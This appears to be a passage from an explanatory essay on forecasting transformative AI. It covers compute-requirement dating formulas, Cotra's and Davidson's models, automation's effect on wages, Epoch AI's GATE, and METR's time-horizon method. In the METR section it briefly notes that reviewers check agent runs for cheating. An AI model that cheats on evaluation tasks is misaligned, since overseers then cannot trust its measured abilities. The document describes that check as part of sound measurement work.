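Once a forecaster has a requirement, whether for one route or for the cheapest of several, a division turns it into a date. Let R be the requirement, C the effective compute of the largest training run today, and g the yearly growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude. Then

years to wait = log₁₀(R / C) / g

The bridge formula works the same way but keeps the budget fixed, whereas here spending can grow too.

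GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is near the middle of Cotra's distribution. The gap is then 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait is 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, until about 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait is 12 / 1.03 = 11.7 years, until about 2032.

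### Where the growth comes from

Four yearly growth factors multiply to give the growth of effective compute:

g = log₁₀(spending × compute per dollar × length of run × algorithms)

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three. She did not model the length of runs separately. At the assumed rates, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and would take until 2051 to grow by 12 orders of magnitude.

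Later measurements are higher than Cotra's rates for every factor. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that spending grows 2.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Compute per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, and a common estimate for algorithmic progress is threefold a year. The last column of the table replaces one of Cotra's rates at a time and keeps the others unchanged.

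| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured | Date with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.41 | 2.4 | 2039 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.32 | 1.49 | 2047 |
| Length of run | 1 | 1.4 | 2042 |
| Algorithms | 1.32 | 3 | 2036 |
| All four together | 2.5 | 15 | 2030 |

Algorithms move the date most, by 15 years, while making the requirement a thousand times smaller or larger moves it by about eight. The first three measured factors multiply to 5.0, which matches Epoch AI's direct estimate that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). The match is partly luck, because the spending figure spreads the cost of the machines over the training period and so already includes some of the effect of longer training.

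### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who is unsure of both the requirement and the growth rate can give each a range. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the requirement lies between 10³² and 10³⁸ FLOP, and an 80% chance that yearly growth lies between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. If the distribution over orders of magnitude is a bell curve for the requirement and a slightly skewed one for growth, the median date is 2036 and the 80% range is 2030–2043. Fixing growth at its median narrows the range to 2032–2040, while fixing the requirement narrows it only to 2032–2042. The threefold uncertainty in growth therefore widens the range of dates slightly more than the millionfold uncertainty in the requirement.

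That calculation assumes a growth rate that is unknown but steady. If growth instead varied from year to year around a known average, fast and slow years would mostly cancel out, and the range would be much narrower.

Cotra's model uses a distribution for the requirement but single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, objected that this made the model overconfident. In a 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Hobbhahn and suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

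### Cotra's dates

Cotra's published forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A simplified version of her calculation shows how she arrived at 2052.

1. Spending on one run reaches $1 billion in 2025. At four times the 2020 amount of compute per dollar, that buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Algorithms are by then about four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run amounts to 1.6 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP.
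3. A requirement of 10³⁵ is another 7.8 orders of magnitude away, or 20 years at 2.5-fold a year.
4. Spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of US output in the early 2040s, after which growth slows to about 1.8-fold a year. This moves the date from 2045 to about 2047.

Her median is later still, partly because she puts 10% of her probability on requirements beyond all six hypotheses. The probability rises slowly between 2052 and 2100 because she limited every input. For example, she assumed the price of compute would fall by six orders of magnitude and then stop falling.

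In an earlier Astral Codex Ten review, from 2022, Alexander tested how sensitive the forecast was to its assumptions. He changed the weights on the hypotheses, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of output, slowed economic growth, and assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every 18 months and the price of compute would halve only every three and a half years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did little. But he had sped up algorithmic progress and slowed the fall in compute prices at the same time. Their combined improvement is 1.7-fold a year at Cotra's rates and 1.9-fold at his, so the test could hardly show how much either one mattered.

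In Hadshar's comparison with the 2022 forecasting tournament, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' inputs, even though her requirements stay almost the same. When the tournament asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%, so they evidently didn't believe the model even with their own inputs.

### What went wrong with the dates

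By 2026, few forecasters still predicted a date in the 2050s. The most detailed comparison of assumed and actual growth is John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). It uses a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which adds AI's help with AI research to Cotra's approach. In Davidson's model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's measurements implied about 12-fold.

Crox also lowered the requirement. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and were equivalent to about 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson had assumed a gap of six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. From these figures, Crox calculated a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original.

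| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The simple formula gives a date close to the one in the last row. Going from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² is an increase of 5.3 orders of magnitude, which takes 4.9 years at 12-fold growth a year and gives late 2029. Crox then allowed for a slowdown in spending and tried several scenarios, whose average date is 2030. The most aggressive scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

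In his retrospective, Alexander attributes the 2030 date to putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model. Crox says those figures explain only about half of the change. The rest depends on his own judgment that AI could already do 2.5% of research tasks, which he calls the more debatable of the two updates.

#### The figure for algorithms

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the 2012 one. The newest needed 44 times less compute, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

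She then slowed this rate to one halving every two to three years. Researchers had been able to work directly on the image test, whereas nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that didn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that some readers would adjust the rate the other way.

Alexander blames the source of the estimate more than Cotra's adjustment to it. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the source used an easy task, matching a 2012 image classifier, on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Halving the required compute every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain a year. Cotra lowered that to about 1.3, but even 1.7 is far below three.

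#### Alexander's reading

Alexander concludes that the method worked and that the forecast was off because of one wrong number, the estimate of algorithmic progress. He thinks that correcting this number alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, and he treats the episode as encouraging for forecasters.

The error was probably less concentrated than that. He says Cotra and Davidson assumed 3.6-fold annual growth, which is also his figure for the growth Epoch AI measured in physical compute, excluding gains from algorithms. But Cotra's long-run rates and Crox's account of Davidson's model both give about 2.5-fold. Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025, which may explain some of the difference. In Davidson's model, physical compute initially grew about 1.9-fold a year, while Crox cites measurements of four-fold to five-fold. On a logarithmic scale,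 that gap is about as large as the error for algorithms.

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander also compares Cotra's forecast with what people expected in 2026. If those expectations are wrong, the verdict on her model changes too.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* repeats. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI was than the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they hardly describe the algorithms of 2020. The dating formula needs a requirement tied to a particular year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, dating the estimate five years too early or too late changes it by a factor of 243. Other parts of Cotra's calculation, such as the amount of data a network needs, are based on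 the networks of her time.

### Were the inputs tuned?

In 2022, Alexander found it unsettling that four of Cotra's six hypotheses gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although their compute requirements varied enormously. The median on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was also close to 2050, at 2052. Rapid growth in compute partly explains this agreement. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by almost 16 orders of magnitude over 40 years, so very different requirements produce similar dates. That growth doesn't explain why the dates centre on 2050.

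A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher figure for algorithms, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter was describing ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit, and noted as evidence that Cotra later moved her dates in the same direction as general opinion, while saying that the change came mostly from thinking and discussion rather than events.

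Alexander replied that looking into the matter had made him believe this less. Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only one of its kind, so Cotra had little freedom to choose another number, and her date would have been much too late even if she had raised theirs.

The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, listed about five reasons for earlier dates, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020. This shows that she had room to choose, but it is not evidence that she chose in order to reach a respectable answer. The commenter conceded that this suspicion is hard to disprove, and that Cotra's update came before the largest shift in general opinion, which happened when ChatGPT was released.

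### How fast algorithms improve

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates of the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a gain of about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of threefold a year. Because Epoch AI's estimate is about training a model and Gundlach and colleagues' is about the cost of running one, their similarity doesn't confirm either.

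Other measurements range much more widely.

- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in language modelling between 2012 and 2023, and a later argument that correcting a statistical bias lowers it about tenfold. Over 11 years, that correction reduces the yearly gain from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a fivefold yearly gain among Meta's LLaMA models, with a 95% interval from twofold to tenfold. The models' capability scores rose by 0.30 a year more than their extra compute explained, and each 2.7-fold increase in compute was worth 0.18, which gives e^(0.30/0.18) ≈ 5. If compute were worth only 0.12, the same scores would imply a 12-fold gain.
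- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It compares each model with the cheapest later ones that reached the same capability.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the 60× estimate objected that it depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Later developers could match these models with much less compute because there was so much waste to remove. This kind of progress helps predict how soon a task becomes cheap after a machine first does it. A forecaster who wants to predict when a machine will first do the task needs to know how fast the most efficient methods are improving.

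#### Gains that depend on scale

The value of an algorithmic improvement may depend on the size of the training run, but effective compute treats it as a fixed multiple of compute. Suppose two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the old method's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^−0.05 and the new method's to C^−0.06. To match the new method trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the old one would need 16 times as much compute. At 10³⁰ FLOP it would need 250 times as much, so the measured value of this one discovery grows with the size of the training run.

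*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by comparing LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, with early and modern transformers, the kind behind today's language models. The measured rate of progress depended on which older algorithm the researchers used as the reference, and combining several improvements could yield less than the product of their separate gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes, for lack of data to test it, that scale makes no difference. If much of the gain does depend on scale, algorithmic progress will slow whenever compute growth does, so a forecaster can't project the two separately.

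Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the gain may come from better training data. In that case the rate could differ a great deal between tasks, because better data for programming wouldn't help a network find cracks in bridges.

Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress also affects the starting point. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP in 2025. Its size in effective FLOP depends on how much algorithms had improved since 2020, and the same rate of improvement affects how fast the remaining gap closes. The table assumes a requirement of 10³⁵ effective FLOP and physical compute that keeps growing fivefold a year.

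| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP in 2025 | Remaining gap (orders of magnitude) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 6.8 | 2032 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5.9 | 2030 |
| Tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ | 3.3 | 2027 |

### Limits to growth

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by then.

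| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between successive training steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips should reduce the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer training by a factor of three, or 24 together. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were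 using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

Figures from 2026 suggest that growth could slow sooner for lack of chips. According to Epoch AI's November update, training compute is growing fivefold a year, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The share of the world's new chips used by the largest runs therefore roughly doubles each year. This can continue for a while because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their share also doubled each year, they would be using all AI compute within about two years. Developers also need chips to serve customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than the supply.

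After that, frontier developers' compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes. Even maintaining the current pace would be hard. If compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold. Spending would then reach $13 trillion a year within five years, more than a tenth of the world's output.

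Longer training runs will also stop contributing to growth in training compute. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends the largest will reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, if they can get them.

A forecaster can include a slowdown by using a different growth rate for each period. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year from 2025 to 2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that, while algorithms continue to improve threefold a year. The largest run in 2030 then uses 2 × 10²⁹ physical FLOP, the size that Epoch AI considered feasible, and effective compute reaches 10³⁵ in 2031, only a year later than without the slowdown. The delay is longer for larger requirements. If spending also stops growing in 2030, so that effective compute grows only through cheaper chips and better algorithms,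 the date for a requirement of 10³⁸ moves from 2033 to 2036, and it moves later still if algorithmic progress also slows.

### Too early at first, too late in the end

The formula estimates the year when somebody can afford the training run, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She therefore warned that the model's probabilities are too high for near dates, because data and testing lag behind, and too low for distant ones, because other routes to transformative AI appear.

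Her model gives an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Suppose, purely for illustration, that data and testing add two years, and that from 2035 there is a 1% chance each year that another route succeeds. With the delay alone, the model's figures become the chances before 2032, 2052 and 2102. Including the other route leaves the chance before 2032 at 8%, but raises the chance before 2052 to 55% and the chance before 2102 to 89%.

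In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra called such corrections considerable but thought they were smaller than the uncertainty inside the model, where the requirement alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Judged by the forecasts of 2026, the largest error was in the model's growth rates, not the requirement. It made her near-term probabilities too low, whereas she had warned that they might be too high.

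## From one task to the whole economy

The dating formula turns one requirement into one year. That is enough for bridge inspection, but an economy contains a vast number of tasks, and a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI gives no hint of how much work machines could do with 10³². Forecasters who care about the years in between replace the single requirement with a spread. They rank all tasks by the compute each one needs and work out what share of them is within reach:

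Φ(C) = share of tasks that need at most C

As compute grows, Φ rises from 0 towards 1. Its shape determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once. Economists then model how the share of tasks that machines can do affects output and wages.

### Ten tasks, ten workers, forty machines

Korinek and Suh work this out for a continuous range of tasks, but ten are enough to see how it goes. Suppose an economy needs ten tasks in equal measure and has ten workers and forty machines. At any task a machine can do at all, it does as much as a worker. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts y₁ to y₁₀ of each task:

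output = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)

At first the machines can't do any of the tasks, one worker does each task, and output is 1. Once machines can do five of the tasks, eight machines work on each of those and two workers on each of the others, so output is 10 / (5/8 + 5/2) = 3.2. The wage is what one more worker would add to output, and the table gives it as a multiple of its starting value.

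The last two columns give the date of each step if effective compute grows tenfold a year. With even spacing, each task needs half an order of magnitude more compute than the one before. With a long tail, each tenfold increase in compute automates a fifth of the remaining tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Years, even spacing | Years, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
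| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Never |

Wages rise at first because machines do plenty of some tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages later fall because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Once eight tasks are automated, there are five machines on each automated task and five workers on each of the others, and from then on an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. In general, labour stays scarce only while the number of machines per worker exceeds Φ / (1 − Φ). With even spacing, wages fall from 2.6 back to 1.0 in one year.

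More machines would delay the fall in the wage. With 400 machines, the wage would still be about 11 times its starting value when machines can do nine tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But once machines can do the tenth task, the wage drops to 1.0 no matter how many machines there are.

### Whether the list of tasks has an end

Much therefore depends on whether there is a last task. There may be one, because the brain's computing power is finite, which suggests a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is no such limit, some work always remains for people, and wages depend on how quickly it shrinks. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep rising in the long run if the share of tasks left to people falls by less than about 18% a year. The long tail in the table shrinks slightly too fast for wages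 to keep rising.

They simulate four cases:

- *Business as usual.* The share left to people falls by 1% a year. Output grows about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace.
- *Full automation in 20 years.* Wages rise a little, then collapse before machines can do everything. Output ends up growing 18% a year.
- *Full automation in five years.* Wages collapse after about three years.
- *A burst of automation followed by a long tail.* Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

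The 20-year and five-year figures come from a public estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, so the simulations show the consequences of an assumed date but don't help forecast it.

The optimistic cases are also fragile. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about ten years. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks always remain that only humans can do. Automating research has the opposite effect on wages, because faster technical progress raises the return on everything, including labour. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so the net result is unknown.

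### Davidson's gap

Korinek and Suh leave the compute requirements open. Davidson (2023) estimates them in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He considers only cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or does with the brain. He weights these tasks by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is that training an AI to do all of them would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20%. He counts AI as able to do a task only if firms would profit from adopting it and could reorganise their work around it within a year.

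The 20% mark is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought that a single success such as driverless cars might account for 5%, and that at 50% the world might already have been transformed. Automating 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

He calls the distance between the two figures, four orders of magnitude, the *effective FLOP gap*. (The even spacing in the ten-task table has the same slope.) The evidence for its size is indirect:

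- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points. That suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.
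- If AI can learn the easiest fifth of tasks from feedback every ten seconds but the hardest require a month, the gap is more than five.
- Firms find it awkward to automate part of a job. An AI good enough to take over a fifth of all work without much reorganisation may therefore be close to taking over the rest, which makes the gap smaller.

Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. None of this evidence measures the spread of requirements across actual jobs.

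### AI that speeds up its own development

If only people improved chips and algorithms, crossing the gap would take about 12 years in Davidson's full model. AI cuts this to about five by doing part of the research. Suppose it can do a share x of the research tasks. Researchers then concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their output by 1 / (1 − x). Developers can also run far more copies of the AI than there were people doing the automated tasks, which helps further, but only up to a point, because the human tasks hold everything back. On Davidson's best guess, the total gain lies between

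1 / (1 − x) and (1 / (1 − x))³

so automating half the tasks speeds up research between two and eight times, and automating three-quarters speeds it up between four and 64 times. Better chips and algorithms then raise effective compute, which raises x.

Because of this feedback, a wider gap surprisingly brings full automation sooner if the requirement for full automation stays fixed. A wider gap lowers the 20% mark, so AI reaches it earlier and has longer to help with the remaining research. With a narrower gap, full automation comes later, but the change is more abrupt.

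Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. In the middle 80% of runs that reached full automation this century, going from 20% to 100% automation took between 0.8 and 12.5 years, with a median of about three. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gives with the same requirements. By the time a developer could afford 10³⁶ FLOP of training, it could also run something like 10 trillion copies of the finished AI. Using that running compute to let a smaller model think for longer might lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, which would bring Davidson's best-guess date about five years closer.

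The model leaves out delays in adopting AI and shortages of training data, so Davidson lengthened his estimates somewhat to allow for them. Trent Kannegieter thought he should have lengthened them further, and gave five arguments for later dates in a review that Davidson encouraged him to publish. The comments on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* partly discuss how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, a much more pessimistic assumption about this delays full automation by about five years. Switching to his aggressive inputs has a larger effect, moving full automation from 2040 to 2027. Crox's recalculation showed that faster growth and a lower requirement can move the date by a similar amount.

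### GATE: adding the investors

Davidson assumes how fast spending will grow once the world notices what AI can do. *GATE* (2025), a paper and interactive model from Epoch AI, derives spending from the returns that automation would bring. Its rule for the share of tasks that AI can do is

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

where T is the requirement for full automation, C₀ is the level at which automation starts to spread, and f₀ is the share that AI can do already. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same share. The distance from C₀ to T is Davidson's gap again.

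Being able to do a task is of little use without the compute to do it at scale. GATE therefore converts running compute into *digital workers*:

digital workers on a task = running compute assigned to it / running compute that one worker's output needs

For example, if matching one worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around the clock, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, then 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year supplies a million digital workers. In GATE, the compute per worker rises steeply with the difficulty of the task. It rises further if the largest training run is smaller than the task requires, and if the shortfall is large enough, the task can't be automated. More training compute therefore expands the range of tasks AI can do, and more compute for running the models adds digital workers to each task.

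In Epoch AI's GATE model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over time. World pay totals about $50 trillion a year, so the planner invests enormous sums in AI long before it produces much. The launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports that the default settings immediately put 20% of world output into AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the figure for 2025 at $25 trillion. Actual investment in 2026 was closer to $1 trillion.

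In the model, world output can grow more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and more than 30% a year once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho had expected the remaining human tasks to restrain growth more. They then added three conservative assumptions at once: investors underrate the benefits of research, they fear that automation may stop at 30% of tasks, and nobody who loses work to AI moves to other work. When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the last century.

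These results should not be read as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho call the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely", and Epoch AI warns that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns. They still think the results count against economists who are confident that AI can't cause explosive growth, and that the investment figure is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

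That second inference is weak. Investors with much to gain chose to spend a small fraction of what the planner would, and the planner still spends 15% of world output after the first two cautious changes. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including fear of regulation, the cost of robots, and some flaw in the model that investors can see. Such a flaw would also affect the growth results, because the early investment produces the digital workers.

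Reviewers criticized GATE from opposite directions. The economist Ben Golub admired it but thought its qualitative predictions might be fragile, because it assumes that the degree to which human and AI work complement each other never changes. It could change if, for example, an AI that starts by doing routine work for an experienced professional ends up supervising or replacing that professional. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE in effect ignored AI that is faster or better than any person, and found that its 95th-percentile scenario was slower than his own median. Potlogea and Ho take some comfort in getting criticism from both directions, but the sizes of the two possible errors are unknown, so they may not cancel out.

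### Does one scale order all tasks?

All three models order tasks by a single number. The order doesn't have to match what people find hard, but it should stay the same whichever method developers use. Recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that it does.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that AI systems can now finish programming tasks that would take a person a week, including writing their own version of an existing program after seeing only how it responds to various inputs. Yet the best models still miscounted things in pictures that people count easily, and OpenAI's agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code to serve models. Compute alone probably doesn't explain this unevenness. Code is plentiful and computers can test it, so good data may be part of why programming came early. A task with scarce data could stay out of reach even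 with ample compute for tasks that seem harder.

Epoch AI concedes in the *GATE* paper that a single measure of effective compute doesn't distinguish improvements that make old tasks cheaper from those that make new tasks possible. The paper also cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP, even with more chips.

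The best reply is that errors on single tasks partly cancel in the total. In its earlier defence of the compute-based approach, Epoch AI cited a 2023 study in which average scores over broad collections of tasks rose smoothly with scale, even though some narrow abilities appeared suddenly. This supports drawing a smooth curve for the whole economy, but it doesn't show how steep the curve should be or when a particular task will be automated.

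OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the slope. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the seven-month rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours amounts to about 37 percentage points per order of magnitude, compared with 20 in Davidson's best guess. But part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, and Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that the gap may be narrower than four orders of magnitude, at least for AI research.

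### Physical work

Davidson's 100% figure excludes manual work. GATE includes it, but only by assuming software can replace all labour, which Epoch AI admits is unrealistic because many tasks will need robots. Epoch AI also found few attempts to measure how well skills learned in simulation transfer to real robots.

Robotics made some progress in 2026. Clark reports a demonstration in which an Anthropic model, working alone, completed robot tasks 20 times faster than the previous human record. That is impressive, but speed in a demonstration is poor evidence about how much a robot plumber would cost or how reliable it would be.

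Suppose AI automates everything people can do remotely and nothing else. Epoch AI cites an estimate that nearly 40% of American jobs can be done remotely. If those jobs also make up 40% of the economy's tasks, and the people who did them move to physical work, then under Davidson's formula output would rise to between 1.7 and 4.6 times its old level. Spread over ten years, that would add between 5% and 17% to annual growth. Growth from this source would then stop until machines could do some of the physical work.

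### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

The top of that range depends on how strongly the tasks complement each other. The three models use the same formula with different values, and the table gives the largest possible gain if the supply of machines is unlimited and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Model | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | 4-fold | 100-fold |
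| GATE (labour input only) | 6-fold | 350-fold |
| Davidson | 8-fold | 1,000-fold |

The models nearly agree at 50% but differ by a factor of ten at 90%. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that there is very little evidence for setting this value. Buildings and equipment may also limit output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold without additional equipment.

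In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher estimates when AI will be able to do particular tasks in their own job, such as rebuilding GATE's web interface, but doesn't conclude from this that they will lose the job by early 2029.

Golub adds that new tasks may appear as old ones go, for instance taking part in trials of drugs that AI has designed. Korinek and Suh's point about prompt engineering, that new jobs only recombine old tasks, doesn't apply to this example, because a drug trial needs human bodies, which no amount of compute can supply. Korinek and Suh also find that enough "nostalgic jobs", work that a society chooses to keep human, would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything else. In the ten-task economy with 400 machines, the wage is 11 if the tenth task is kept human and 1 if it is automated.

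## Checking a forecast against capability trends and past forecasts

The dating formula depends on a compute requirement that nobody has measured. To check its dates without using that requirement, forecasters can extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI completes, and they can look at how accurate past forecasts for particular tasks were.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR states time horizons in human time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

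1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can score. The set used in early 2026 has 228.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It estimates the rest.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that cheated.
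4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points make b about 0.8. The same curve gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for 99% success, the standard in the bridge example. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

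A two-hour horizon means a model succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, so they overstate how long a regular employee would take.

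### The trend and a worked example

The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
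| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

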